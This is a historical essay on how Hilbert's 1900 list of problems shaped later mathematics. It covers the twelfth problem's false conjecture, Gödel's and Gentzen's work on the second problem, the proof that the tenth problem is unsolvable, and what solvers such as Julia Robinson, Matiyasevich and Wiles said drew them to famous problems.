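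Gray quotes the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre as saying in 1986 that the solution had "all but killed the problem". Serre could think of only one further question in that direction, and expected it to have no applications. As a young topologist, he had badly wanted to solve the problem himself but "could get nowhere". This is a rare record of a very good mathematician working on the problem without success, though he did not say that its place on Hilbert's list attracted him. Its fame may well have played a part, since Weil had singled it out in 1947, when it was one of the best-known unsolved problems on the list.

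The sixth problem is much looser. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to give physics axioms, as he had done for geometry, starting with probability and mechanics. He named four physicists who had already written on the foundations of mechanics, including Ludwig Boltzmann. He thought Boltzmann's work suggested the more specific task of deriving the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms by a rigorous limiting process. Hilbert lectured on the axioms of physics several times but published little on them.

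People have since read the problem in several ways. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* lists axioms for classical mechanics from 1903 as one partial answer, and 2025 work on fluid dynamics by Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma as another. Deng, Hani and Ma derived equations of fluid flow from the motion of colliding particles, which is close to the task Hilbert took from Boltzmann. But Boltzmann had started on this before 1900, and physicists and mathematicians had good reasons to continue it whether or not Hilbert recommended it. Researchers can nearly always connect their work to a problem this broad afterwards, so a reference to Hilbert is weak evidence of why they began it.

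### The mistake in the twelfth problem

The twelfth problem is about number fields. A number field consists of the rational numbers, some added algebraic numbers such as √5, and everything that arithmetic can make from them. A larger field is an abelian extension of a smaller one if it comes from adding the roots of an equation whose symmetries commute, meaning that the order of applying them doesn't matter.

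Every abelian extension of the rational numbers lies inside a field generated by roots of unity, which are the values of a single function, e^(iπx), at rational numbers x. Hilbert wanted something equally simple for imaginary quadratic fields, which come from adding the square root of a negative number to the rationals. His candidate was the modular function j, a standard function of a complex variable. In effect, he conjectured that the values of j at the elements of such a field, together with roots of unity, generate all its abelian extensions. He believed this could be proved "without very great difficulty". The larger part of the problem was to find functions that do the same for every other number field.

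Schappacher (1998), in *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem*, writes that Hilbert's idea would have shown "a marvellous economy of nature", with one function, j, serving all imaginary quadratic fields. But the idea was false, because the values of j do not generate enough numbers. One also needs values of elliptic functions, which have a second variable in addition to the one in j.

Class field theory, the general theory of abelian extensions, describes each extension by a condition on remainders, and a weaker condition gives a smaller extension. For a given modulus f, the numbers Hilbert proposed correspond to remainders r with r² ≡ 1, but the extension needed corresponds to r ≡ 1 or r ≡ −1. These conditions agree when f is a power of an odd prime, but not when f is 15. The square of 4 is 16, which leaves remainder 1, but 4 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 15. It is 1 modulo 3 and −1 modulo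 5. Such mixed signs make the first condition weaker, so Hilbert's numbers give too small an extension and his conjecture fails.

Most of the people who repeated the error were close to Hilbert. Rudolf Fueter wrote his thesis on the problem under Hilbert in 1903, and two years later published a proof with a mistake in group theory. Heinrich Weber, who had taught Hilbert, gave another proof in his 1908 algebra textbook and overlooked the mixed signs. In 1912 Erich Hecke, also a doctoral student of Hilbert's, wrote that Fueter had proved the conjecture, and added in a footnote that Fueter would soon fill a few gaps. Instead, Fueter published a counterexample in 1914, showing that Hilbert's method cannot produce the fourth root of 1 + 2i from the field generated by i, the square root of −1. Takagi proved the correct theorem in 1920.

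Schappacher argues that Hilbert's authority delayed the correction by these 14 years, because Fueter and Weber already had the tools to refute the conjecture early in the century. He attributes their errors to carelessness or wishful thinking, "apparently guided by Hilbert's claim". Hilbert did not work on the problem after 1900, but he supervised the thesis that Takagi finished in 1901. In it, Takagi used elliptic functions to generate all the abelian extensions of the field generated by i. Some of these extensions were counterexamples to what Fueter claimed two years later, and Schappacher thinks Hilbert was better placed than anyone to notice this.

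A copied mistake is unusually good evidence of influence. If Hilbert had only labelled work that was going ahead anyway, researchers would have had no particular reason to make the same mistake. But in an encyclopedia article of 1900, Weber published a vague conjecture that agreed with Hilbert's, and Schappacher thinks he probably wrote the article before the Paris lecture. An expert could evidently make this mistake without Hilbert's influence. Errors can also last a long time without a famous mathematician's endorsement. Weber's early proofs of the theorem on roots of unity contain a basic miscalculation that apparently nobody noticed until 1979.

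Hilbert's mistake about the history is a clearer sign of his influence. He attributed the conjecture to Kronecker, who had probably meant to use elliptic functions as well. Fueter repeated the attribution, and so did Hasse in 1926, six years after Takagi's proof, without having checked it. When Hasse went through Kronecker's papers in 1930, he concluded that Hilbert had misread Kronecker.

The mathematical error probably did less harm than 14 years suggests. Takagi's proof needed a general theorem about abelian extensions that, by Schappacher's own account, Weber could not easily have proved 15 years earlier. An early counterexample would have spared Fueter and Weber some wasted effort, but the correct theorem might still not have been proved until about 1920.

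The benefit is also easy to exaggerate. Weber and Hilbert had both published on class fields before 1900, although the Simons Foundation credits the twelfth problem with giving rise to class field theory. Takagi drew a good deal on Hilbert's teaching and on one of Hilbert's earlier proofs, and he started from a special case rather than from the conjecture about j. The list may have mattered more to Fueter, who worked on the twelfth problem directly. Hilbert began developing the functions he hoped to use for fields beyond the imaginary quadratic ones in 1893–94, before the list existed, and he gave his notes to Blumenthal to work out.

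### The seven problems compared

| Problem | State in 1900 | What followed | Most plausible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd: cutting up tetrahedra | Bricard had published the key condition; Birkenmajer had an unpublished solution | Dehn solved it in 1900 | Labelling |
| 5th: continuous groups | Lie had a theory; Schur had weakened one of its assumptions | Solved in 1952, with little left to do | Redirection, probably through the problem's fame |
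| 6th: axioms of physics | Boltzmann and others were at work on mechanics | Partial answers from 1903 to 2025 | Labelling, with some framing |
| 7th: transcendence of a^b | Hermite, Lindemann and Hurwitz had related results | Two independent proofs in 1934 | Some redirection, partly through Siegel |
| 8th: Riemann hypothesis | Famous for 41 years | Open until 2026 | Labelling |
| 12th: generating number fields | Kronecker, Weber and Hilbert had a partial theory | Error corrected in 1914, correct theorem in 1920, general case open | Framing, including a false conjecture |
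| 19th: analytic solutions | Picard and others had treated particular equations | Bernstein's proof in 1904 and a large field | Framing, probably with acceleration |

The last column records judgements, and other readers of the same histories could reasonably disagree with them. These seven problems also cannot show how much of the whole list was influential, because all of them have written histories, and people are more likely to write about a problem that led to further work or went wrong in an interesting way. None of the seven can be compared with a similar question that Hilbert left out, so nobody can say how quickly mathematicians would have solved them if he had not listed them.

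### Precise and vague problems

Hilbert believed that "definite and special problems" attract people most and often have the most lasting influence. He wrote this just before the twenty-third problem, which is neither definite nor special. UC Davis' *Dissections of Polyhedra and Hilbert's third problem* says that most of the 23 ask for general programmes, and that the third stands out because it asks for a counterexample. Schappacher, by contrast, thinks a good problem should be open or vague enough to keep people busy for a long time, perhaps a century.

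Of the seven problems, the precise ones produced more work that can confidently be connected to Hilbert. Bernstein, Gelfond and Dehn each answered a question he had written down. But nobody has counted the papers on the precise and the vague problems, and a count would be hard because it is unclear which papers on the foundations of physics belong to the sixth problem.

The nineteenth and fifth problems are both precise, and mathematicians solved both much as Hilbert had hoped. But the nineteenth led to a large field, while the fifth, in Serre's view, led almost nowhere, so precision does not explain which problems led to more later work. The difference seems to be whether the solution gave people a method for other questions. Schneider went on from the seventh problem to prove related theorems about elliptic and abelian functions. Dehn needed his number for only two tetrahedra, but in the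 1960s Jean-Pierre Sydler proved that any two solids with equal volumes and equal Dehn numbers can be converted into each other. Halas writes that the corresponding question for curved spaces remains open. Precise questions can be fruitful even when the answer is no, as with the second and tenth problems.

Vague problems stay open longer, partly because nobody can finish them. The sixth, a call to put physics on axioms, cannot be refuted by a counterexample, and on some reading it would still be open however little Hilbert had influenced physics. The twelfth combined a precise conjecture about imaginary quadratic fields with a much more open request. The conjecture was wrong, but it was precise enough that one fourth root could refute it, which made it possible to correct.

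## Hilbert's second and tenth problems and the fields their negative answers created

Hilbert's second problem asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. The tenth asked for a procedure that determines whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Hilbert assumed that mathematicians could find both. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that the axioms cannot establish their own consistency. In January 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, completed a proof that no such procedure exists for the tenth problem.

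### The second problem

Hilbert used "arithmetic" to mean the theory of the real numbers, including √2 and π, for which he had recently published axioms. He could show that the axioms of geometry are consistent if those of arithmetic are, by building a model of geometry out of numbers. He had no simpler theory to which he could reduce the consistency of arithmetic in the same way, so it needed what he called a "direct" proof. He was convinced that someone could find one by adapting known methods from the theory of irrational numbers. He also thought that such a proof would settle whether the real numbers exist, because he held that a mathematical object exists if its definition leads to no contradiction.

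Few people in 1900 saw Hilbert's second problem as a problem. When Minkowski first read it, he called it "highly original" to set as a task for the future something mathematicians thought they had long possessed (Rowe 2023, *On the Origins of Cantor's Paradox*). After the lecture, Peano remarked that Padoa had dealt with the matter. This was apparently a misunderstanding, since the published text of Padoa's talk does not mention the second problem or Hilbert's axioms.

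Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent set of axioms that covers basic whole-number arithmetic and whose consequences a computer could list. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove G. If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if the axioms are consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. The second is that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. The reasoning above can be carried out within the system, so the axioms prove that their consistency implies G. If they also proved their consistency, they would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

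In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen nevertheless proved that the usual axioms for the whole numbers are consistent. He used ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω² and ω^ω. Gentzen assigned an ordinal to each proof and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller ordinal. A sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so no proof of a contradiction exists. The ordinals he needed are all below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every part of his argument can be proved from the axioms except the principle that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever.

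Whether this solves the second problem depends on which of Hilbert's writings one goes by, and the Simons Foundation gives the problem's status as "It's complicated". Rowe notes that people sometimes credit Gentzen with a positive solution, but that his methods went beyond Hilbert's restrictions. Those restrictions date mostly from the 1920s, when Hilbert wanted consistency proofs to use only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. The 1900 text does not contain them, and Gentzen's method may be acceptable by its standards. But the 1900 problem concerns the real numbers, and Gentzen's proof covers only the whole numbers.

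Gödel wrote that his result did not contradict Hilbert's viewpoint, since there might be elementary arguments that the formal system could not express. Nobody has found any that prove the system consistent. According to Gray, mathematicians have not agreed on a starting point that is simple enough to convince everyone and strong enough to yield all of set theory.

### The list and the programme of the 1920s

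Hilbert's programme, his hope of reducing all of mathematics to a mechanical procedure, took shape about twenty years after his list of problems, and Gödel and Turing were responding mainly to the programme. Many accounts nevertheless describe the tenth problem as a special case of the programme, as Koymans and Pagano (2026) do in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*.

Hilbert returned to the second problem at the Heidelberg congress of 1904. Bertrand Russell had by then found a contradiction in the logic on which Gottlob Frege had tried to build arithmetic, so proving consistency looked more urgent than it had in Paris. Hilbert sketched a consistency proof for a few simple axioms and suggested treating a proof as a formula and studying it mathematically. Rowe sees some of the beginnings of the later programme in this work. In 1917 Hilbert called for axioms for logic itself.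 By 1922 he was in a dispute with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected much of the usual reasoning about infinite sets, and he developed his theory of proofs partly in response.

Hilbert's programme had resources that a single entry on a list could not provide, including two assistants, Wilhelm Ackermann and Paul Bernays, who worked on it with him. In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann published a logic textbook that stated the decision problem, the problem of finding a method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists".) The book also left open whether its rules could prove all the formulas that are true under every interpretation. Gödel proved that they could in his doctoral thesis the following year. He announced his first incompleteness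 theorem in Königsberg in 1930, the day before Hilbert gave a lecture there that ended "We must know. We shall know."

Alan Turing settled the decision problem in 1936, in a paper that names it in the title. To prove that no method exists, he first had to define a method. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and argued that such machines can do whatever a person can do by following fixed instructions. He then showed that no machine can determine how every machine will eventually behave. The best-known version of this question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. A method for the decision problem would answer such questions, so no such method exists. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion a little earlier from a different definition.

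The list influenced these developments mostly through Hilbert himself. In the case of the second problem, it probably did little more than announce his future research. It made more people aware of a question that he worked on for three decades, but he had already raised that question in print with his axioms for the real numbers, before the Paris lecture. Russell's paradox and Brouwer's criticism would still have reached him if he had lectured on something else.

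### What the tenth problem asks

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 5 has the solution x = 1, y = 2, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Over the centuries, mathematicians had solved many such equations, usually with a new trick for each kind. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for one process that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Matiyasevich (1992) writes in *My collaboration with Julia Robinson* that this is the only decision problem among the 23, meaning an infinite set of yes-or-no questions to be answered by a single method.

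Half of such a method is easy. A computer can try all possible values one after another and will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there isn't, the search never ends, so the hard part is determining when to stop.

The proof that no method exists compares two ways of describing a set of whole numbers. A set is listable if a computer program can print its members one by one, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. A set is Diophantine if some polynomial equation containing n and other unknowns has a solution exactly when n belongs to the set.

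The composite numbers are a simple example. They are the n for which

n = (x + 2)(y + 2)

has a solution with x and y in 0, 1, 2 and so on. For n = 15, x = 1 and y = 3 work, since 3 × 5 = 15. For n = 7 nothing works, because 7 is not a product of two numbers that are both at least 2. To list the composites, a program can go through all pairs (x, y) and print the product each time: (0, 0) gives 4, (0, 1) gives 6, (1, 1) gives 9. The same recipe works for any equation, so every Diophantine set is listable. With the composites one can also tell when to stop looking, because neither factor can be larger than n. Most equations come with no such limit.

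The converse, that every listable set is Diophantine, is hard to believe even for simple sets. In *Hilbert's Tenth Problem is Unsolvable*, Davis (1973) gives one-line equations for the composites and for the numbers that are not powers of 2, but warns that the proofs for the primes and the powers of 2 are "not at all easy".

Once the converse is established, the tenth problem falls to an argument that goes back to Cantor. Koymans and Pagano give it in roughly this form:

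1. Number all the equations of the required kind, and let D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on be the sets they define.
2. Let U be the set of all n that belong to Dₙ. A program can list U by searching for solutions to all these equations in turn, so U is Diophantine.
3. Suppose Hilbert's process existed. It would tell us for every n whether n is in U, so a program could also list the numbers outside U.
4. The set of numbers outside U would then be Diophantine too, which means it would be Dₖ for some k.
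5. But Dₖ would consist of the n that are not in Dₙ. So k would belong to Dₖ exactly when it does not, which is impossible.

### From 1944 to 1970

The definitions this argument needs were available by 1936, but few mathematicians outside logic knew them. In *Recursively enumerable sets of positive integers and their decision problems* (1944), the logician Emil Post complained that such mathematicians were mostly oblivious to the new work, partly because of its "forbidding, diverse and alien formalisms". The paper also suggested that the tenth problem called for a proof of unsolvability. Post taught at City College in New York, where he introduced a student named Martin Davis to the problem.

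By 1953 Davis had shown that an equation with one added clause of the form "for every k up to y" can define any listable set. He conjectured that the clause was unnecessary. Julia Robinson's interest began with her teacher Alfred Tarski's guess that the powers of 2 are not Diophantine. She showed that exponentiation is Diophantine if some Diophantine relation between two numbers a and b lets a outgrow every fixed power of b but always stay below b^b. In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Robinson proved that every listable set can be defined by an equation in which unknowns may also appear as exponents, as in 2^x, so proving Davis's conjecture now required only finding one relation of Robinson's kind.

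Other experts did not see how close the 1961 result was to settling the tenth problem. A reviewer wrote that it was probably "not closely connected with Hilbert's tenth problem", since its proof used no deep number theory. He also doubted one consequence of the conjecture, that every Diophantine equation can be reduced to one with a fixed number of unknowns. That consequence turned out to be true, and Matiyasevich and Robinson later reduced the number to 14.

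Matiyasevich took up the problem as a second-year student in 1965. His adviser, Sergei Maslov, told him to prove it unsolvable, and added that it was known as Hilbert's tenth problem, "but that does not matter to you". Maslov also told him not to bother with the American papers, because the Americans had not succeeded. After several years without success, Matiyasevich gave up. In the autumn of 1969 he decided not to read a new paper by Robinson, but a Soviet journal sent it to him for review. The paper contained an idea he could use, and he had a proof by 4 January 1970.

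Matiyasevich's relation used the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which grow exponentially. An equation can pick them out, because neighbouring ones satisfy x² − xy − y² = ±1. The difficulty was expressing a number's position in the sequence using only equations. For this he used the fact that if the square of Fₙ divides Fₘ, then Fₙ divides m. For example, the fourth Fibonacci number is 3, its square 9 divides the twelfth, 144, and 3 divides 12. Divisibility is easy to express as an equation, so he could use this fact to constrain the position m.

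Matiyasevich derived the fact from a theorem that Nikolai Vorob'ev proved in 1942 but published only in 1969, in the third edition of a popular book. Matiyasevich wonders whether the problem would have been solved ten years earlier if the first edition had included the theorem. That is speculation, but the main difficulty in the 1960s does seem to have been a missing piece of elementary number theory. More attention to Hilbert's list might have helped someone find it, though the few people working on the problem knew exactly what they needed.

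### Other number systems

After 1970 Matiyasevich asked what happens if one looks for solutions in other number systems. The natural candidates were the rings of integers of number fields, such as the numbers a + bi with whole a and b. If an equation can define the ordinary whole numbers inside a larger ring, a method for deciding which equations have solutions in that ring would give one for the whole numbers, and none exists. Jan Denef used the Pell equation, x² − dy² = 1, to define the whole numbers in many of these rings. Bjorn Poonen showed in 2002 that the others could be handled with a suitable elliptic curve, an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b whose solutions can be combined to make new ones. In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin completed the argument by assuming an unproved conjecture.

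Koymans and Pagano removed that assumption in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (2024). Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman gave an independent proof in 2025. The answer is therefore no for the ring of integers of every number field. Koymans and Pagano also derived the same answer for every infinite ring built from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

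The rational numbers are not such a ring, and their case remained open until October 2026, when OpenAI's AI proved that no method exists for them either. A month later Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, proved the stronger result that an equation can define the whole numbers within the rationals. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?*, trace the main strategy to Thanases Pheidas, who proposed it around 2000. Assuming the abc conjecture, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, have since extended the result to fields such as the rationals with √2 added. These papers all mention Hilbert in the title or opening lines, but he did not ask their questions, which came from the methods of 1970.

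### Can a false assumption make a problem more useful?

Hilbert asked mathematicians to devise a process for Diophantine equations, assuming that one existed. A list may do the most good where its author is confidently wrong like this, partly because a precise and confident question gives a sceptic something definite to refute. If Hilbert had been right, number theorists would have kept extending their methods to more equations, much as they had since antiquity. Proving him wrong required a statement about all possible methods, including those nobody had thought of, and therefore a definition of a method. Similarly, mathematicians can give a proof without a general theory of proofs, but they need such a theory to show that no proof exists.

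Hilbert half expected this sort of outcome. He said in his lecture that mathematicians sometimes fail because they seek a solution "in an incorrect sense", and that a proof of impossibility then settles the matter. His example from physics was the perpetual motion machine. After failing to build one, people asked what must be true of the forces of nature if such machines are impossible, and this led them to the conservation of energy. Davis considers the negative answer to the tenth problem very much in the spirit of the lecture.

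The other mistakes on Hilbert's list support the idea less. His false conjecture in the twelfth problem mostly wasted people's time. In the thirteenth he thought it likely that certain equations of the seventh degree have no solution in terms of continuous functions of two variables, and Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov proved the opposite in 1957. In the fourteenth he asked for a proof that certain systems of functions always have a finite basis, and Masayoshi Nagata found a counterexample in 1959. In the twenty-first he asked for a proof that certain differential equations always exist. Most people believed the proof Josip Plemelj published in 1908, which evidently gave them little reason to look for a counterexample, and Andrei Bolibrukh found one only around 1990. None of these errors led to a field comparable with computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot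 do, probably because one well-chosen example or construction was enough to correct each of them and nobody had to define a new general concept.

The tenth problem required a definition of an algorithm, which nobody had in 1900, but it did not lead anyone to create one. Davis points out that the methods for proving that no algorithm exists came much later, from logicians. The problem's false assumption that there was an algorithm to find had no visible effect for over thirty years. The decision problem of 1928, which was not on the 1900 list, fits the argument far better. Hilbert posed it as confidently as the tenth, but it concerned formulas with exact rules, and within eight years Church and Turing had defined computation in order to refute its assumption.

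### Computability theory without the list

Computability theory would very probably have arisen anyway. Church, Turing and Post arrived at equivalent definitions of an algorithm at about the same time, Post without knowing of Turing's work, which suggests that the idea was within reach by the mid-1930s. Gödel's work and the decision problem had brought it within reach. Hilbert's programme would probably have existed without the second problem too, since Hilbert is unlikely to have needed his own list to become interested in axioms.

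The tenth problem had more influence on how logicians used the theory once they had it. Post passed it to Davis and Maslov passed it to Matiyasevich, both times as a good target for an unsolvability proof. It was a prominent target partly because it was Hilbert's, despite what Maslov said about the name. But logicians also found such targets elsewhere. In 1911 Dehn, who had solved the third problem, asked for a method to tell whether two expressions built from a group's generators stand for the same element. This question, called the word problem, was not on Hilbert's list. Pyotr Novikov proved in 1955 that there is no such method, 15 years before Matiyasevich's proof. The two problems differ in difficulty, so Novikov's earlier proof doesn't show that being on the list had no effect, but it does show that a decision problem could attract logicians without being on it.

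Even without Hilbert, someone would probably soon have asked whether an algorithm can decide if a Diophantine equation has a solution, since these equations are among the oldest subjects in mathematics. Tarski's guess that the powers of 2 are not a Diophantine set had already led Robinson to ask whether exponentiation is Diophantine. A proof that it is turned out to be the last step needed to show that no such algorithm exists.

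## What solvers say drew them to a listed problem

If Hilbert's list changed what people worked on, prestige is a plausible reason. Solving one of the problems could make a mathematician's name, which gave ambitious young people a reason to try. Weyl wrote in his 1944 obituary of Hilbert, *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*, that anyone who solved one of the 23 problems joined the "honours class" of mathematicians. This reward changed what people worked on only if they knew about it in advance and chose a problem they would not otherwise have tried. The most direct evidence is what solvers, and those who wrote about them, have said about why they started.

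Weyl went to Göttingen at eighteen, mainly because his school's director was a cousin of Hilbert's and gave him a letter of recommendation. He didn't understand most of Hilbert's lectures that term, but he resolved to read everything Hilbert had written and spent the summer working through the *Zahlbericht*, and the list plays no part in his story. Weyl compares Hilbert to the Pied Piper and, as an example of his personal power of suggestion, recalls someone saying that Hilbert had "forced us all" to find his problems important. He adds that Gauss and Riemann were mathematicians of no less stature but never gathered a school of followers, because they lacked Hilbert's appetite for company. Weyl's account is therefore good evidence of the problems' prestige, but he mostly credits Hilbert's personality for drawing people in.

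### The reward

According to Reid, in *The autobiography of Julia Robinson*, everyone who contributes to solving a Hilbert problem gets a great deal of attention, even for partial progress. Paul Cohen received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1966 for work that, as Gray notes, settled the first problem. Julia Robinson's honours came from her part in solving the tenth. In 1975 she became the first woman mathematician elected to the National Academy of Sciences. Berkeley's press office had to ask the mathematics department who she was, and was told "Professor Robinson's wife". The university then offered her a full professorship with a quarter of the usual teaching, which suited her poor health.

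Honours like these might simply reward a hard theorem, whether or not it is on a list. Robinson's career allows a rough comparison. Around 1950 she worked at RAND, a research organisation in California, which was offering $200 for a proof about a method of finding good strategies in games. In this method, two imaginary players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the average of the other's past moves. The question was whether the process always converges to a solution of the game. John von Neumann had looked at the problem, and several people at RAND had tried to prove that it does. Robinson proved it, but she couldn't collect the prize because she was an employee. The mathematician David Gale later told her that he considered this the most important theorem in elementary game theory, but she mentions no honour that came from it.

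Julia Robinson also thought that her husband, Raphael Robinson, was a much better mathematician than she was, and that his work got too little notice because he preferred "neglected problems". She was hardly impartial about his work, and a single theorem in game theory is not equivalent to two decades on the tenth problem. Still, both comparisons suggest that a problem's fame adds something to the credit for solving it.

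### How they came to the problems

Robinson denied that the fame of Hilbert's tenth problem drew her in. She first heard of Tarski's guess about the powers of 2 in 1948, from Raphael, who had been talking to Tarski. She was sure that Tarski had the tenth problem in mind, but she was not thinking of it herself at first. If she had been, she said, she would probably never have tackled the question. She liked that it required working backwards from the solutions to the equation, and she thought she would have worked hard on it even without any connection to Hilbert.

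Hilbert's list may still have influenced Julia Robinson through Tarski, much as it reached Theodor Schneider through Siegel's lectures. It may also have kept her working on the tenth problem. Once she saw the connection to her own work, she returned to the problem for over twenty years, and on every birthday she wished that someone would solve it, not necessarily herself. Few people could have risked spending so long on one problem, but she had no regular university post for most of those years, and Reid has her say that nobody ever required her to publish results.

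The problem's fame became an embarrassment for Matiyasevich. He writes that a second-year student could reasonably try a famous problem, but that it "looked ridiculous" to continue for years without success. One professor asked him at every meeting whether he had solved it yet, and joked that otherwise he would not be able to graduate. He once announced a proof and found the mistake while presenting it. He had given the problem up by the time he became a postgraduate in 1969. A journal drew him back by sending him Robinson's paper, and it chose him because of his earlier papers on the subject, so his failed years did help him in the end. But if prestige was at work, his career prospects should have pulled him towards the problem, and before that they had pushed him away from it.

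Robinson and Matiyasevich both describe fame as a deterrent, which the simple prestige argument leaves out. A famous problem has usually defeated good researchers, and a failure is easy for others to notice. A list might therefore attract confident researchers and put off careful ones, and it isn't obvious that the confident ones are better at solving problems. Fame couldn't deter Schneider, because he didn't know whose problem he was working on.

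Serre did not explain what had attracted him to the fifth problem. He mentioned his failure with it only in passing, in Chong and Leong's *Interview with Jean-Pierre Serre* (1985). Elsewhere in the interview he said that he had never had a research programme and worked on whatever interested him. He often started from an idea rather than a question, and tried it on one problem after another. The failure evidently did him little harm. He wrote a thesis on a different part of topology and won a Fields Medal in 1954, at 28.

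Only Bieberbach fits the prestige argument well. He contributed to the eighteenth problem by proving that in a space of any given dimension there are only finitely many kinds of repeating pattern. Gray thinks he was after the fame and calls him "opportunistic and power-seeking", but cites no letter or diary as evidence. Bieberbach later became a committed Nazi and lost his post in 1945, which may well influence what people now say about his motives as a young man.

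The one person in this group with a reputation for ambition was described that way by somebody else, while those who described their own motives talked about curiosity. This could be because ambition is rare among mathematicians, or because it is common and they prefer not to mention it. Some solvers were clearly indifferent to rewards, such as Grigori Perelman, who turned down a million dollars, but nobody can check this for most of them. Solvers' own accounts probably understate the effect of prestige.

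### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, who proved it, gave interviews about his motives more freely than most solvers. At ten, he found a book about the theorem in his local library in Cambridge, England. In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, he says he knew from that moment that he would never let the problem go. As a teenager he tried methods that Fermat might have used, and as a student he learned eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods.

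When Andrew Wiles became a researcher, he stopped working on Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Raussen (2016), in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*, that the available techniques were about 130 years old and that he had seen even very distinguished mathematicians "come to grief" on the problem. By then, he said, professional number theorists had all but forgotten it. Hilbert had apparently reasoned the same way decades earlier. According to Singh, in *Who is Andrew Wiles*, Hilbert said he would need three years of preparation and could not spare them for "a probable failure". The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits how the profession generally behaved. Fermat's problem was more famous than any on Hilbert's list, but its fame did not keep experts working on it.

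In 1986 the American mathematician Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from the modularity conjecture, a central open question of modern number theory. The conjecture states that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients can be built from certain highly symmetric functions. Each such curve has a level, a whole number that determines which symmetries the functions must have. Gerhard Frey had suggested turning a supposed solution of Fermat's equation, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, into the elliptic curve

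y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

If the modularity conjecture is true, Ribet's theorem implies that this curve has level 1. But no elliptic curve has level 1, so neither the curve nor the solution of Fermat's equation can exist.

When Wiles heard the news from a friend, he decided at once to try to prove the modularity conjecture. His childhood dream, he told NOVA, was now "a respectable thing to work on". Even partial results on the conjecture would be worthwhile, whereas years spent on Fermat's equation alone could easily have produced nothing. In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize in 2005, he wrote that the new approach also used exactly the theories he had studied at Cambridge and Harvard. He worked on the proof for seven years and told almost nobody, because he thought that anything to do with Fermat would attract too many spectators.

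Fame drew Wiles to Fermat's Last Theorem, and he then waited until the problem seemed ready to be solved. He had not been trying to prove the modularity conjecture, although it was already important before 1986. Ribet's theorem then meant that a proof of the conjecture would also settle Fermat's problem, though by Wiles's own account nobody had any idea how to approach the conjecture. A famous problem thus led him to work on a less famous one that mattered more to his field. This is the clearest case in these accounts of fame changing someone's work, but Hilbert's numbered list played no part in it, because the list did not include Fermat's problem.

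### Problems a child can understand

Fermat's problem could attract Wiles at ten because understanding it takes only school arithmetic, which is true of hardly any of Hilbert's 23 problems. Asked how to interest teenagers in mathematics, Serre told Chong and Leong that teachers should mention open questions, since pupils tend to think that only subjects such as physics and biology have any. His examples were Fermat's problem, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and whether infinitely many primes have the form n² + 1. Hilbert mentioned Goldbach's conjecture only as part of his eighth problem, alongside the Riemann hypothesis. Wiles considered the Riemann hypothesis the greatest problem left after Fermat's, but said it could not be stated simply.

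E. T. Bell, an American number theorist who also wrote for general readers, probably did more than Hilbert to bring Wiles and Robinson into research. He wrote the book Wiles found, and his *Men of Mathematics* gave Robinson her first idea of what a mathematician was. She was then studying mathematics at a small state college in San Diego, where neither mathematics professor had a doctorate, and had supposed that her degree led only to teaching.

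### How reliable the accounts are

People tend to tidy up the story of how they chose their work, especially when they tell it often. In a speech accepting the King Faisal Prize, Wiles (1998) goes straight from his failed childhood attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem to 1986, when he "fell once more under its spell". Only longer accounts mention the years in which he deliberately avoided the problem, and without them a reader would greatly overestimate how steadily its fame had affected him. The library book is *Fermat's Last Theorem* in the note for the Shaw Prize but *The Last Problem* in the interview with Raussen. Wiles also can't remember whether he told his doctoral supervisor, John Coates, about his interest in Fermat. These details are minor, but explanations of what led him into number theory depend on memories just as old.

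Constance Reid wrote her sister Robinson's "autobiography" in 1985, when Robinson was dying of leukaemia, and read it aloud to her for correction. It describes a choice made 37 years earlier. Matiyasevich's memoir gives the same account of Tarski's role, but he took that part from Reid, so it isn't independent confirmation.

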